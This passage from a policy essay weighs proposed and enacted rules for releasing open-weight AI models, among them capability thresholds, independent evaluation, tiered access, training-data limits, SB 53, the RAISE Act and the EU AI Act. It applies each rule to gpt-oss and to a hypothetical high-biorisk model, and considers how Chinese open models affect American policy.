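Lawmakers often use the amount of computing power instead because it is much easier to measure. NTIA used a similar measure, the number of parameters in a model, to show why such proxies become outdated. The Biden administration mentioned tens of billions of parameters in its definition of a potentially dangerous model. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion, did better on several benchmarks than the older Llama 2 70B. NTIA also noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. A size limit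 is useful for deciding which models to test, but not for determining which are safe.

### Independent evaluation before release

Several proposals would put someone other than the developer in charge of testing. NTIA wanted the government to define which models need testing before their weights become widely available, and to publish the results where possible. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the administration's review programme, which reportedly leaves out open models, should include them, and that Congress should eventually make such reviews mandatory.

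AI developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that companies claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

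This would give developers a reason to accept outside testing, which voluntary programmes mostly fail to do. It would also produce more American open models. But the schedule would put pressure on the evaluator, because each failed test would delay a release that the company had promised and the government wanted.

The Manhattan Institute wants models that are strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and concedes that the range between those limits may be narrow. In biology, there could be no range at all. If the best Chinese open model were just below High, an American model that beat it across the board might well reach High. The developer would then have to make the model better at everything except dangerous biology. The filtering experiments suggest this is possible for small models, but nobody has shown it for a leading one.

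A rule requiring outside evaluation works only in combination with a threshold for passing. METR reviewed OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, but not the decision to release the weights. That review would have satisfied a rule that required only outside involvement, but not one that required an outside verdict. The High model would fail if the evaluator's limit were at High or lower.

### Release in stages

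The Centre for Future Generations would allow most models to be fully open and put the more dangerous ones on restricted tiers. Credentialed researchers could get a model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share patient data. Other researchers could use a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never receive the weights. The centre accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

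Thinking Machines Lab, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed something similar. According to SmarterX, access would begin with a monitored API and widen to full open weights only when the evidence supported it. This approach suits open release because the company can learn from the reversible stages before taking a step it can't undo. However, monitoring customers shows only how people use the intact model, and the worst misuse would probably involve a tampered one.

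The restricted tier has a worse weakness, which is that a single leak turns a restricted release into an open one. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. If 200 research groups held the weights and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. (These numbers are invented, but the result isn't very sensitive to them.) Sandboxes are safer because there is no file to leak, but they give researchers less freedom.

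Under a tiered rule, gpt-oss would probably have qualified for full release. The public wouldn't get the High model, but vetted researchers might get access to it, preferably in a sandbox.

### Limits on dangerous training data

Another kind of rule would control training data. NTIA listed limiting access to datasets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards among the measures that might reduce the risk without restricting the release of model weights. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat the governance of biological data as a separate part of prevention, alongside general AI models, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis.

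The best argument for data limits is that, in the filtering experiments, filtering withstood retraining far better than refusals usually do. A rule could also exempt most biology data, which has nothing to do with what makes a virus spread or kill. Biological models such as Evo 2 can't usefully refuse requests, so limiting their training data is one of the few safeguards available.

The main difficulty with restricting data is that much of it is already public, and people can train it back into a model or let the model look it up. Restrictions would therefore be most effective for new, unpublished data. They would also slow some vaccine researchers, who need the same data.

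A rule restricting training data doesn't depend on what the finished model can do, so neither case has a clear answer under it. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text, but whether that would have been enough depends on what the rule listed. The High model would be evidence that the data limits had failed, yet a company that had followed them could still publish it.

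### State and European law

California, New York and the European Union have laws that apply to open releases, but none of these laws bans a model simply for being dangerous and open.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to deploy a model. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of that assessment and describe any role outside evaluators had. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

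SB 53 lets a large developer set its own limit in its framework, but a developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Meta could therefore be breaking California law if it published a model that its framework required it to withhold. The penalty is tiny for Meta, and a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

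SB 53 also addresses the marginal-risk argument by excluding information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains similar information, but can't excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that Kimi K3 already provides it.

New York came closer to restricting release. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers. The amended law drops the ban, resembles California's law, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a comparable ban. The original RAISE Act would probably have blocked the High model's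 release, while the amended one only requires the company to explain its decision.

The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. The exemption excludes models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate their risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, although withdrawal has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

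Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice promise not to release a model with systemic risk unless they have judged the risk acceptable, but they write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves. The Centre for Future Generations writes that the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning downstream users, because open models are so difficult to monitor after release.

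OpenAI thought gpt-oss was worth testing as a potential weapon, but the model was probably too small for the strictest parts of all three laws. The American laws weren't in force, and the model was too small for them anyway. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours of training. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, so the run can't have used much more than 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations at that precision. The real figure was probably less than half of that, since chips never run at full speed for weeks. Both figures are below the European threshold, unless regulators counted a lot of work outside the main training run.

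### The two cases compared

The table assumes that each rule applied at the time, except for the three laws at the bottom, which it takes as they stood.

| Rule | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Imagined High model |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 plan | Allowed; evidence did not justify limits | No answer until officials set thresholds |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Allowed; published weights exempt | Allowed; published weights exempt |
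| Developer choice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Marginal risk, compared with open models | Allowed | Stopped, until someone publishes an equal |
| Fixed limit at High capability | Allowed, on OpenAI's rating | Stopped |
| Independent evaluation | No answer; no outside verdict on release | Stopped if the limit is High or lower; otherwise no answer |
| Staged release | Probably allowed | Stopped for the public; perhaps open to vetted researchers |
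| Limits on training data | No answer; depends on the data listed | No answer; the rule covers data, not release |
| California's SB 53 | Allowed; not in force, and model too small | Allowed with a published assessment, unless the company's framework forbids it |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Allowed; not in force, and model too small | Allowed on similar terms from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Allowed; probably below the threshold | No automatic answer; the Commission could restrict it |

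None of these rules would clearly have prevented the release of gpt-oss, so someone can think OpenAI was right to publish it and still want a release rule. The disagreement is about the High model, whose release only proposed rules or company policies would stop. American law would allow it, though California would require more paperwork than elsewhere.

A fixed limit combined with an independent evaluation comes closest to a usable rule, provided the evaluator tests a tampered copy of the model and finishes before the company uploads the weights. The limit defines what counts as a failure, and the outside evaluator keeps the company from judging its own model. The rule would still depend on tests that experts disagree about, and a cautious limit would sometimes block a harmless model.

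### If Chinese developers publish anyway

The strongest objection to any American rule is that it wouldn't bind the foreign companies that now publish many of the best open models. NTIA conceded in 2024 that the risks would persist if other countries didn't impose similar restrictions. The June 2026 episode seemed to illustrate this problem. Commerce's letter led Anthropic to switch off two American models, and within days Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

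*To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an article in Mint by investors at Andreessen Horowitz, adds that talk of restrictions does damage even when no law passes. It says American policymakers treated open models as a threat for two crucial years after ChatGPT's launch, which discouraged American developers and let Chinese ones fill the gap. The timing fits this only loosely, since Meta published Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 405B during those years and no federal limit on open weights ever took effect. Price is at least as good an explanation for the Chinese developers' gains. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports the House committees' finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

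The objection holds if a Chinese company has already published a model at High capability, because an American ban on equally capable models would then give up their benefits and protect almost nobody. The first open model at High may well be Chinese, since Kimi K3 was ahead of the American open models of mid-2026.

The objection is much weaker when the American model would come first, as in the imagined case. A ban would then delay open access until a Chinese developer caught up. On Ryan Greenblatt's very rough estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year, a six-month delay would prevent 50,000 expected deaths, before counting the benefits of openness that led him to favour release overall. The delay would also be useful because the federal rules on DNA screening don't take full effect until October 2027. Publishing the American model would also help Chinese developers, who could build on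 its weights.

China may not keep publishing everything. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that Beijing may now need limits too. That same month, China's commerce ministry was considering curbs on foreign downloads of Chinese weights, according to the Hindustan Times article. By October there was a formal proposal for new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. Such controls would probably serve commercial and strategic aims more than biosecurity, but they show that the Chinese government could stop a release if it wanted to.

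The two governments might therefore agree on a limit. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that open weights are unusually suitable for an agreement, because researchers anywhere can download a model and check whether it meets a standard. Both countries also want open models to thrive, and an attack using one could turn the public in both countries against such models. However, outsiders can only check a model after it is published. The check would expose a country that broke the agreement, which should discourage cheating, but it couldn't undo the release.

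The opinion article in the Hindustan Times proposes that America compete instead, by publishing the world's most capable open model after removing its dangerous abilities. That would give businesses a reason to leave Chinese models, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, who would choose a Chinese model that still had those abilities.

Some rules can apply directly to Chinese models. The EU AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The United States could require American hosting sites to remove dangerous weights, as NTIA suggested, though this would hinder casual users more than determined ones. Limits on new biological data would be harder to get around than either, because a Chinese developer can't train on data that nobody has released. But Chinese laboratories also produce such data, so even these limits would eventually need the Chinese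 government's cooperation.
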